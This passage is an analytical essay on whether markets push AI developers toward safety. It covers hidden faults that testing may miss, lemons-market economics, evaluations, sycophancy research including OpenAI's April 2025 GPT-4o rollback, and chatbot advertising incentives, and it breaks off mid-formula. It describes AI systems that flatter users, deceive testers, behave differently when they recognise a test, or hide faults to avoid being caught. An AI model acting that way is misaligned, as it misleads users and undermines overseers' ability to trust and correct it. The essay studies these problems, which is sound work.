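A more ambitious argument is that buyers don't need to recognise safety, because the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. Researchers usually assume the opposite. They use the term *Alignment Tax* for the extra money, computing power or developer time needed to align a system, or the performance lost by aligning it. On this view, the best case is a tax of zero, which leaves no reason to sell an unaligned model.

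Researchers at AE Studio, a software company that also studies alignment, argued in *The Case for a Negative Alignment Tax* that aligning a system could make it more capable. Even a company interested only in profit would then have to build aligned systems to keep up with its competitors.

Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with more questions, or with an insult. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The method made models less toxic and less dangerous, and much better at conversation and following instructions. All the leading companies adopted it, and the essay suggests they did so because they couldn't compete without it. AE Studio developed the idea in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of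 AI*, which compares alignment to the F-16 fighter's lightweight design, an approach military leaders at first dismissed as naive.

Replies to the original essay pointed out a weakness in its RLHF example. RLHF teaches a model to answer questions, which customers want, and to refuse dangerous requests, which many customers find annoying. It can be profitable overall even if the refusals reduce profits, so a company that cared only about sales might keep the question-answering and weaken the refusals. A harsher reply argued that people can reward only what they can see, so RLHF trains models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad. Models may then look well aligned while more serious problems remain.

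AE Studio's researchers concede that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't work for much more advanced systems, and they do not claim to have the robust technique they hope for. Their argument still explains much of what has happened. Companies got chatbots to follow instructions and stop insulting people without a law requiring it, because nobody wants to pay for a rude chatbot that ignores requests.

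In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with part of the argument. He treats safety as one of the things an AI system can be good or bad at, and expects it to become essential to usefulness as AI agents do more work on their own. A company can put up with a chatbot that sometimes writes a silly paragraph, but an agent with access to the company's bank account has to be safe to be useful at all.

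Markets and institutions take time to adapt, so Barak doesn't conclude that safety will take care of itself. Everyone involved in commercial aviation has strong reasons to prevent fatal accidents, and there is now only about one in 16 million flights. But it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre to roughly a hundredth of what they had been. Barak thinks AI could change as much in ten years as transport would in going from bicycles to spaceships. Aviation also has a simple measure of success, whether the plane landed safely, while general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

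Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund that invests in AI safety startups, is more hopeful. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he argues that people board planes without hesitation because decades of safety work earned their trust, and that the $300 billion cybersecurity industry has likewise made online business possible. He expects AI safety companies to become profitable in the same way. But he thinks the profit motive alone probably won't prevent the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten humanity, even though he would gain financially if it could.

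### Faults that buyers notice and faults they cannot see

Barak's worry is about time, but even if markets adapted quickly, buyers still couldn't see some faults. They notice wrong answers, ignored instructions, and data leaks once they become public. They then complain or change supplier, which gives the company a reason to fix the fault. They can't respond this way to a fault they don't know about. For example, a model might have picked up an unintended goal in training, or it might behave well only when it appears that someone is testing it.

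In *How We Could Stumble into AI Catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) invented a story to show how success with the first kind of fault could mislead people about the second. In the story, companies sell AI systems for customer service. The early systems give false information about products, explain how to do dangerous things, or say offensive things that end up in the news. The companies train them to stop, and as far as anyone can tell, the training works. Some people celebrate and say that "the market takes care of it", since a company needs a safe system to have a product.

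Karnofsky replies that this kind of training can produce a superficial improvement while the big risks stay in place. Later in the story, more powerful systems fake research data and steal money, and the companies train those behaviours away as well. Reported incidents become very rare. An optimist charts the decline and predicts that a large enough model will have no incidents. A sceptic answers that the systems may have become better at not getting caught.

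The story is meant to illustrate a danger and is not evidence that the danger is real. It does show that the chart would look the same in both cases, so neither the companies nor their customers could use it to tell which case they were in. Karnofsky's wife is Anthropic's president, so one might have expected him to have more faith in the commercial argument than most critics.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars. A crash test gives a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash. A steering wheel fault will probably show up on a quiet road, and the worst outcome tends to be a few accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why people may learn much less from testing an advanced AI system.

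He names the first after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won seven Tours de France and seemed clean while officials were catching his rivals using drugs. Investigators later found that he had been doping throughout his career. If testers catch a model deceiving them less often after training, it may have become more honest or better at deception.

The second reason is that companies test an AI system while they can still change it or switch it off. They cannot run a realistic test of how it would behave once it had enough power to stop them. The king in *King Lear* has a similar problem, because two of his daughters flatter him until he gives them his kingdom and then turn on him.

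Karnofsky's third reason is that the systems people most need to study may not exist yet, so researchers are like doctors who can experiment only on mice. He expected this problem to be temporary, but feared companies would be deploying the new systems everywhere by the time researchers could examine them. His last reason is that systems far beyond human ability might behave in ways nobody can anticipate.

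He ends with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only an interview or a trial period. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child for now, and some want to steal the money. All of them may do well in the trial. Competition adds more applicants, but it doesn't help the child tell which ones are honest.

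Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Want to win the AGI race?*, thinks that hidden dangers could still hurt a company's business. If many experts believed a system had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, he expects that journalists, employees, boards and governments would obstruct its release, as drug regulators would with an equally risky medicine. Solving alignment would then be worth a great deal of money, because a company would need a convincing solution before it could sell its best product.

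This pressure comes from the whole of society, so Aschenbrenner's argument supports competition combined with law and does little to support a theory that relies on customers alone. His argument also depends on people being worried. He predicts frightening demonstrations that would alert the public to the danger, but a system that hid its faults well would provide fewer of them. He admits that the response might be a "dumpster-fire", intense but not necessarily focused on the most useful things.

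### What happens when careful and careless systems look alike

When buyers can't see an AI system's faults, they face the problem Akerlof described for used cars. Suppose a carefully built system costs 8 to supply and is worth 10 to a buyer, while a carelessly built one costs 3 and is worth 4. Suppose also that sellers charge whatever buyers think a system is worth. If buyers can tell the two apart, the careful seller makes a profit of 2 per sale, compared with 1 for the careless seller.

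Now suppose that buyers can't tell careful systems from careless ones and expect equal numbers of each. A system picked at random is worth 7 to them on average, halfway between 10 and 4, so they will pay 7. At that price the careful seller would lose 1 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only careless systems are left, the price falls to 4. Buyers then pay 4 for something worth 4, so they aren't cheated, but they can no longer get the better system at any price.

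Trust can sustain such a market only for a while. If buyers believed that two in three sellers were careful, they would pay 8. Careful sellers would then break even, while careless ones would make a profit of 5. Sellers who were free to choose would become careless, and buyers would soon have less reason to trust them.

If a credible test costs 1 and only careful systems can pass it, the careful seller can charge 10 again and earn 1 after paying for the system and the test.

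| | Buyers can tell them apart | Buyers cannot tell them apart | A credible test costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful seller | Charges 10, earns 2 | Would lose 1 at a price of 7, so leaves | Charges 10, earns 1 |
| Careless seller | Charges 4, earns 1 | Earns 4 at first, then 1 when the price falls | Charges 4, earns 1 |

With the test, a careful seller earns exactly as much as a careless one. If the test cost any more, sellers would earn more by being careless, so a useful test has to be cheap. It also has to be hard to fool. Suppose equal numbers of careful and careless systems take the test and half of the careless ones pass. Then two-thirds of the systems that pass are careful, so buyers pay only 8 for one. A careful seller has spent 9 and loses money despite passing. With these numbers, the test stops being worthwhile for careful sellers once more than one in five careless systems can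 pass it.

A company can easily say that its system is safe, even if it has been careless. *How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing* discusses "safety washing", or making inexpensive gestures towards safety for show. Buyers who have seen enough of these gestures will reasonably ignore the next one, even when the company is sincere.

The AI market may be worse than the used-car market in one respect. A used-car seller usually knows the car's condition, but an AI developer may not know whether its own system is safe, in which case it can't prove to buyers that it is.

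### From restaurant windows to system cards

Los Angeles County ran something close to the credible test in real life. From 1998 it gave restaurants a letter grade, based on their hygiene inspections, to display in the window. Inspectors had been checking kitchens for years, but now customers could see the result before they went in. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants' revenue became sensitive to their hygiene, inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole improvement, so restaurants seem to have become cleaner too.

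The finding about illness has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. The original study is still good evidence that buyers respond to simple, credible information and that sellers will work for a better grade, but it is much weaker evidence that the better grades kept people out of hospital.

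Public leaderboards, which rank AI models by their scores on standard tests, give buyers an easy way to compare them, and companies clearly care about the rankings. Kahn reports that OpenAI and Google narrowly passed Claude on some coding tests in late 2025, and that within weeks Anthropic released a model that retook most of the top places. Buyers had a good idea of who was ahead at coding, but much less information about safety. Kahn says that public safety benchmarks run by independent organisations support the view that Claude is more secure, but he gives this only one sentence and names no benchmark. Such a benchmark can show how often a model gives in to people who try to talk it out of its rules, but not what the model would do in a situation the testers never tried.

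Even fairly ordinary qualities of an AI service can be difficult for buyers to compare. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined public data on companies that host the same open models and sell access to them. The data were good enough to compare cost and speed, but much less useful for judging whether the answers were equally good. If buyers have trouble learning this about a model whose name they know, they will have more trouble detecting hidden goals.

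A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and what it found, sometimes including results that embarrass the company. It contains far more than a leaderboard does, and specialists can learn a lot from it. But developers usually choose their own tests and write their own reports, without a shared format. A hurried buyer can't easily compare two long technical documents that measure different things.

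Most buyers don't need to read system cards if somebody they trust does it for them. The model by Zhang and colleagues depends on how many buyers can understand a certificate, and an expert intermediary can increase that number. Salesforce may have done this for some of its customers, and a large bank can employ its own specialists. A small firm or a person with a monthly subscription is more likely to rely on reputation, which is based mostly on faults that somebody has noticed.

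Evaluations by outside organisations address the most obvious weakness, that a company has reasons to judge its own product favourably. They are closer to a county inspector's checks, particularly where the law requires audits. The evaluator still needs enough access and time, and still faces Karnofsky's first two problems. A county inspector can arrive unannounced and look in the fridge, but an AI evaluator mostly sees behaviour, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

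Karnofsky hoped that researchers would learn to interpret a model's internal workings, which might reveal deception that does not show in its behaviour. When he wrote, they could decode only parts of large systems. Barak finds this research useful for comparing training methods, but suspects that models' internals are too messy to read as reliably as safety requires. A cheap test for hidden faults that few carelessly built systems could pass would change the economics considerably, and developers would have good commercial reasons to buy it.

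## Whether users choose what is good for them: the evidence on sycophancy

Buyers may fail to punish a fault because they don't see it or because they like it. The best-studied example of a fault people like is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to skip her sister's wedding, and it replies that she did what was right for her. She can read the whole answer and still be pleased with it. Competition would make chatbots friendlier in cases like hers only if she preferred one that asked how her sister felt.

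### How approval becomes a training signal

RLHF relies on people comparing a chatbot's answers, but no company could pay people to judge every answer the chatbot writes during training. Engineers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. The reward model scores each answer, and the engineers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well.

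Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to a bias among the raters as it passes through these steps. In the usual version of the method, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r(A)* and *r(B)*:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))*

Training then multiplies the chatbot's original chance of giving each answer by *e^(βr)* and rescales the results to add up to one. *β* measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

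For example, suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and before this training the model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, which gives agreeing answers a score about 0.41 higher. With *β* at 1, the trained model agrees with the mistake 27% of the time. With *β* at 5, it agrees 65% of the time, so a mild preference among raters has made agreement the model's usual response. If 60% of raters had instead preferred the correction, training with *β* at 5 would have helped the user by cutting agreement to about 3%.

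Whether training on approval makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on what the raters reward. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, wrote 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The corrections scored higher on average on most questions, but the endorsements scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others.

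Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. If they are right, it would matter commercially, because chatbot users do this whenever they click a thumbs-up button.

Researchers disagree about how much flattery real ratings reward. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in a set of ratings collected by Anthropic. But agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separates justified from unjustified agreement in three sets of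 ratings, including Anthropic's. In Anthropic's set, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the two were tied in the rest. The other two sets had smaller gaps, and much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple story that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement is weaker than many assume.

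The result from Chatbot Arena is less reassuring. On this public website, people put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer, which makes it the closest of the three sources to a market. When users made moral or personal claims that the researchers' automated grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In ratings collected from annotators in five countries to study diverse values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The results seem to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what they think they are rating.

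Human ratings may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes an early study that found sycophancy in models before any training on human preferences, and a later attempt that failed to find it in OpenAI's untuned models. Companies also use AI systems instead of people as judges. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness and empathy, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the judges de-emphasized those values.

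### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The company already trained its models on several reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. In an April 2025 update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

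OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the users' positive response.

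Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called the new version too sycophantic and that management overruled them. It adds that this version had won the A/B test because users returned to it more often.

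The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Besides praising people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, of "absurd, unearned praise" in which the model called people visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

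Believers in the market theory can fairly claim this as a success. Users said they disliked the product, and within days OpenAI withdrew it without an order from any regulator. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

But user preference had also helped to cause the fault. Clicks from satisfied users pushed the model towards flattery, and OpenAI released it because more users in the A/B test were satisfied. The company later concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Perhaps the people who complained were different from the ones who had clicked approvingly, or perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but find it creepy after a few days.

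The correction was quick partly because the flattery was ridiculous. Anyone could see from a screenshot that something was wrong with a chatbot that called its users divine. OpenAI's reports mention feedback but not mass cancellations, so the episode is better evidence that public embarrassment can change a company's behavior than that losing customers can. The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, and nobody forced the company to withdraw it.

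### What people prefer in experiments

The best-known experiments on this question come from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments. The 2026 version in *Science*, under the same title, added a third, bringing the number of participants to 2,405.

The researchers first tested 11 commercial models, which endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

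In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Participants who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

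Two experiments with imagined quarrels produced larger effects on people's judgement. In a message to the other person, 50% of participants who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but didn't make it less persuasive. Many called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", which suggests they didn't recognise the flattery.

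These experiments compare a chatbot that always takes the user's side with one that always takes the other side, so a taste for flattery and a dislike of being told off would produce the same ratings. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral answers, but found that people often read them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, filled this gap with a neutral chatbot, made by having one model remove any validating language from another's replies. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged the user's reasoning. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood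 them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it had given the most useful advice.

The preference is real, but 45% of these people chose something else after a fair trial. They are a large group of potential customers for a company willing to sell a franker assistant.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, in four versions that differed only in their instructions. The default version had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They measured each version on standard tests, then had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one version and rate it on a five-point scale.

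| Version | Answers that validated the user | Correct after a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | |
| Default | 78% | 60% | 0.64 higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% | 0.47 higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% | 0.52 higher |

People were least satisfied with the version that was best at sticking to the truth. They also found it less respectful than the other three and trusted it less than the default. However, they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default, so approval stopped rising at roughly the level of flattery the company already supplied. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its manner, because the instructions changed both. They also measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate tasks, so no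 participant knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one.

Earlier experiments sometimes found the opposite. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants trusted a standard model more than one that matched their beliefs, whether or not they could check the answers. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. People trusted the chatbot less when it complimented them and moved its position towards theirs, but more when it moved its position in a neutral tone.

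People may dislike flattery they recognise but enjoy agreement they take for an honest opinion. This would reconcile the results and explain why the April 2025 update failed while the milder sycophancy of ordinary chatbots kept attracting users. It would also be a problem for the market theory, because competition would remove only the flattery that users notice.

### Immediate ratings, continued use and reflection

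"What users prefer" can mean several things. An immediate rating records how someone feels about an answer on first reading it. Continued use shows whether they come back or renew a subscription. A reflective judgement is what they would say after seeing how the advice turned out, or after reading a franker answer.

A company can easily count clicks and renewals, but it learns what users think on reflection only if they complain or change what they buy. A man who apologises to his brother a year late and wishes he had done it sooner probably won't trace the delay to a conversation with a chatbot, and he is even less likely to go back and click the thumbs-down button.

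Ibrahim and colleagues have some evidence that people's considered views differ from their choices. They asked 228 people in advance what kinds of support they wanted with a personal problem. People valued emotional support and reassurance much more from friends and family than from an AI system, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet in a different group, those who chose the sycophantic chatbot did so largely because it made them feel understood. This doesn't prove that anyone chose badly, because the groups were different and people can discover that they enjoy something they hadn't thought to ask for. The participants' ratings in Naveed and Fain's study also fit poorly with an international survey the paper cites, in which truthfulness was the quality people most often said they wanted from AI.

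Ibrahim and colleagues also followed people for three weeks, which is closer to continued use. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times. Throughout the study, users of the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family.

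Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The trial found no sign of serious harm over three weeks, but it suggests that mild harm can build up in a part of life that users have no reason to connect with the product, while every measure the company can see looks excellent.

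When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users said they missed the older model's friendly manner, which is evidence from outside the laboratory about what people want to keep using. In October 2025 the company brought back a warmer tone and added customisable personalities, which The Decoder attributes to users' attachment to GPT-4o. Its evidence for that attachment includes a question-and-answer session on Reddit, which was likely to attract the people who cared most, so it doesn't show what share of users felt this way.

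Some of them had used GPT-4o for over a year, so their preference was more than a first impression. They may have missed its warmth more than its agreement, and the two can be separate, as when a doctor warmly tells a patient to stop smoking. Even so, customers asked for more of something closely tied to the earlier fault, and the company supplied it. The market responded to users in both April and October, although they wanted opposite things.

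### Whether users learn and switch

Defenders of the market can reply that customers make mistakes at first and then learn. This happens with software. If an assistant agrees with a programmer's bad idea, the program crashes that afternoon, and the programmer can easily try the same task on a rival assistant and see clearly which did better.

Users get much weaker feedback on personal advice. The woman who skipped the wedding may find her sister distant for years, but sisters can be distant for many reasons. To judge the advice, she would need to know what would have happened had the chatbot told her to apologise, and she has no way to find out. She could ask a rival chatbot, but tests of 11 models by Cheng and colleagues show that she might well get the same flattering reply. If the replies did differ, she would have to judge which advice was better, and the flattering advice would have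 the advantage of sounding right to her.

In the three-week trial, participants felt increasingly understood by their chatbot, and the increase was largest among users of the sycophantic one. If they were learning to see through flattery, we would expect that feeling to weaken. But the trial was short, and participants could not switch chatbots. The participants who sampled three chatbots could compare them directly, and most still chose the sycophantic one. However, they chose after only a few minutes, before they could act on any advice and learn from the consequences.

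Long use may also make sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the question, much as an assistant's memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points. A user who switches assistants also leaves behind the history stored in the old one, so the new one may feel like a downgrade even if it is more honest.

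Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences might change once they can see the sycophancy, much as someone stops trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. This is the best hope for the market theory, and Sun and Wang's results on compliments give it a little support. It would require a reliable way to show users, while they are enjoying an answer, that it is flattering them.

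In their *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. Their experiments measured what people said they would do after one conversation. That is good evidence that companies have an incentive to flatter users, but weaker evidence about how companies will respond, because a company can resist the incentive.

### What companies have promised, and whether it has worked

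After the April rollback, OpenAI said it would adjust its training and standing instructions to steer models away from sycophancy, and that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It would now treat problems with personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to give "long-term user satisfaction" more weight in its feedback.

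A measure of long-term satisfaction would detect flattery that people tire of, as may have happened with GPT-4o in April. It would miss flattery that people keep enjoying, as users of the sycophantic chatbot did for three weeks. OpenAI's promise to block a launch despite good A/B results means overruling evidence of what users prefer. The company may have commercial reasons for this, such as avoiding another public embarrassment, but a company that follows this rule is using its own judgement about what is good for its users instead of theirs.

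Researchers have proposed changes earlier in the process. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where 60% of raters prefer agreement, a penalty of 0.41 points cancels the advantage of agreeing. To apply it, a company needs a detector that recognises agreement even when a model only implies it, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. After the rollback, experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem was industry-wide and had no easy fix.

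There is little good evidence on whether sycophancy has fallen since then. Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini was still often sycophantic in 2026. With no special instructions, the model accepted users' assumptions without question in half of its answers to personal and social questions. When they described the same conflict from each side, it told both parties they were in the right in 25% of cases. But this was one small model, tested once, and measuring a trend would require running the same tests on successive versions of the same product.

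The tests also don't reliably distinguish flattery from good manners. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote answers written by people so that they began by showing that the writer had listened to the other person. Almost every rewritten answer counted as validating or more positive on a standard measure of social sycophancy. A company that trained its model to show that it has listened could therefore get a worse score even if the model became no less honest.

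Naveed and Fain's objective version shows that a company could easily reduce sycophancy. Written instructions alone raised the model's accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%, with almost no change in its general knowledge. OpenAI or any of its rivals could add similar instructions, but the responses of the 200 people who tried these chatbots suggest that customers would be less satisfied.

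## What the seller is paid for: subscriptions, advertising and engagement

People's taste for flattery affects a company only through its earnings, and companies charge for different things. Suppose a company with 100 users can offer them one of two versions of its chatbot. Version A answers the question and stops. After a month, 80 users remain, and they spend 20 minutes a day with it. Version B ends every answer with a tempting offer to say more. A few people find this annoying, so only 78 users stay, but they spend 30 minutes a day with it.

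| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stay | 80 | 78 |
| Minutes a day for each user | 20 | 30 |
| Income from subscriptions at $20 a month | $1,600 | $1,560 |
| Income from advertising at $0.02 a minute, over 30 days | $960 | $1,404 |

A company that sells subscriptions would release A, and one that sells advertising would release B. Even if B drove away many more people, leaving only 54 users, it would still bring the advertising company $972, slightly more than A earns with 80. Rivals that also rely on advertising would have the same reason to copy B.

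A earns more from subscriptions here only because it keeps more users. If the tempting offers made B a habit and 82 people stayed, B would earn $1,640 in subscriptions and the subscription company would release it too. A product can keep subscribers by being useful or by being hard to give up, and it earns the same income either way. People went on finding the sycophantic chatbot helpful for three weeks, so many of them would probably have renewed a subscription to it.

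### Who pays and what the seller counts

Chat also uses computing power. If each minute costs half a cent, A costs $240 a month to run, and B, with 82 users, costs $369. The subscription company would then make $1,360 from A and $1,271 from B, so it would prefer A even though B keeps more people. A subscriber who talks for longer pays nothing extra, so the company may want her to talk less. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut the number of requests paying subscribers could make, which Kahn calls a stealth price rise.

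Other ways of charging change who pays and what the seller has reason to measure.

| Source of income | Who pays | What the seller counts | Version likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The user | Renewals, and the cost of serving each subscriber | The one people keep paying for without using it too heavily |
| Payment per use | A user or a business | Text processed or tasks run | The one people use most, provided they accept the bill |
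| Enterprise contract | An employer | Renewals, accuracy, money saved | The one that does the employer's work reliably |
| Advertising | An advertiser | Minutes, ads shown, purchases | The one that holds attention or leads to sales |
| Companion app | The user, and often advertisers | Session length, extras sold, renewals | The one people find hardest to leave |

Payment per use, like advertising, earns the company more when people use its product longer, but it also bills users for the extra time, which advertising does not. If users themselves paid two cents a minute, the company would again earn $960 from A and $1,404 from B. But each user of B would get a bill for $18 a month instead of $12, and could decide whether the extra ten minutes a day were worth $6. Under this system, a company earns more from a model that pads its answers until somebody notices, and businesses do watch their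 bills. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told Kahn that the company's new coding tool would not have been good enough without Claude, but would probably have been too expensive if IBM had built it on Claude alone.

Large companies combine these sources of revenue. OpenAI sells subscriptions, charges businesses for access to its models and now carries advertising, so several kinds of payment can influence the same product. Outsiders rarely see the targets that managers set for product teams and have to infer them from occasional reports. For example, OpenAI reportedly released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 after a test in which users came back more often. The company was already counting return visits then, although ChatGPT had no advertising yet.

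### Advertising comes to chatbots

OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that users could avoid them by paying for a Plus or Pro subscription, or by accepting fewer free messages a day. On 31 August OpenAI said that the advertisements were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Google uses both the question and the AI's answer to choose advertisements for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Microsoft draws on what people tell its Copilot assistant for advertising, and Meta uses people's interactions with its AI features to personalise advertising across all its apps.

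OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that's true, sponsors can't buy undeserved recommendations for their products. The arithmetic of versions A and B still applies, because a free user who chats for longer sees more advertisements even when the answers are honest.

Researchers are also studying how to put advertisements inside the answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) argues that this could help pay for running the models, and notes that Google's advertising revenue exceeded $260 billion in 2024. If someone planning a family trip to New York asks about the sights, then hotels, then the budget, a well-timed advertisement would work better and interrupt less. The paper also says that advertisements should not deceive, and that advertisers who bid on individual questions might see private information.

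An advertisement that interrupts less may also be harder to recognise. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to focus on the question, name the advertiser only once, and connect the answer and the advertisement "very naturally" rather than just add the advertisement at the end. The prompt was written for research, not for a company's product, but advertisers would have obvious reasons to like this approach.

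How much such advertisements damage a model's answers depends on what one measures. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling models to serve advertisements lowered their scores by roughly 2% on certain benchmarks. That is a small drop, but a model can do well on a general benchmark and still recommend the wrong product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens (some twenty words) removed the sponsor's advantage in all of them. The request did not work against harmful sponsored products, and it helps only users who suspect a sponsor and know what to type.

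Advertising may also lead users to trust the assistant less or tell it less. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalised features. An assistant with less information about a person usually gives worse advice, so advertising could lower the assistant's quality even if no sponsor influenced its answers.

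Advertising does have a strong argument in its favour, which is that it pays for people who wouldn't pay for themselves. Ji and colleagues model a single platform whose customers differ in how much they value better answers. A customer's valuation, *θ*, lies between 0 and 1, and the platform can't see it. Cheap plans for people with a low *θ* tempt people with a high *θ* to switch down, so the platform counts each customer as worth only

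*v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)*,

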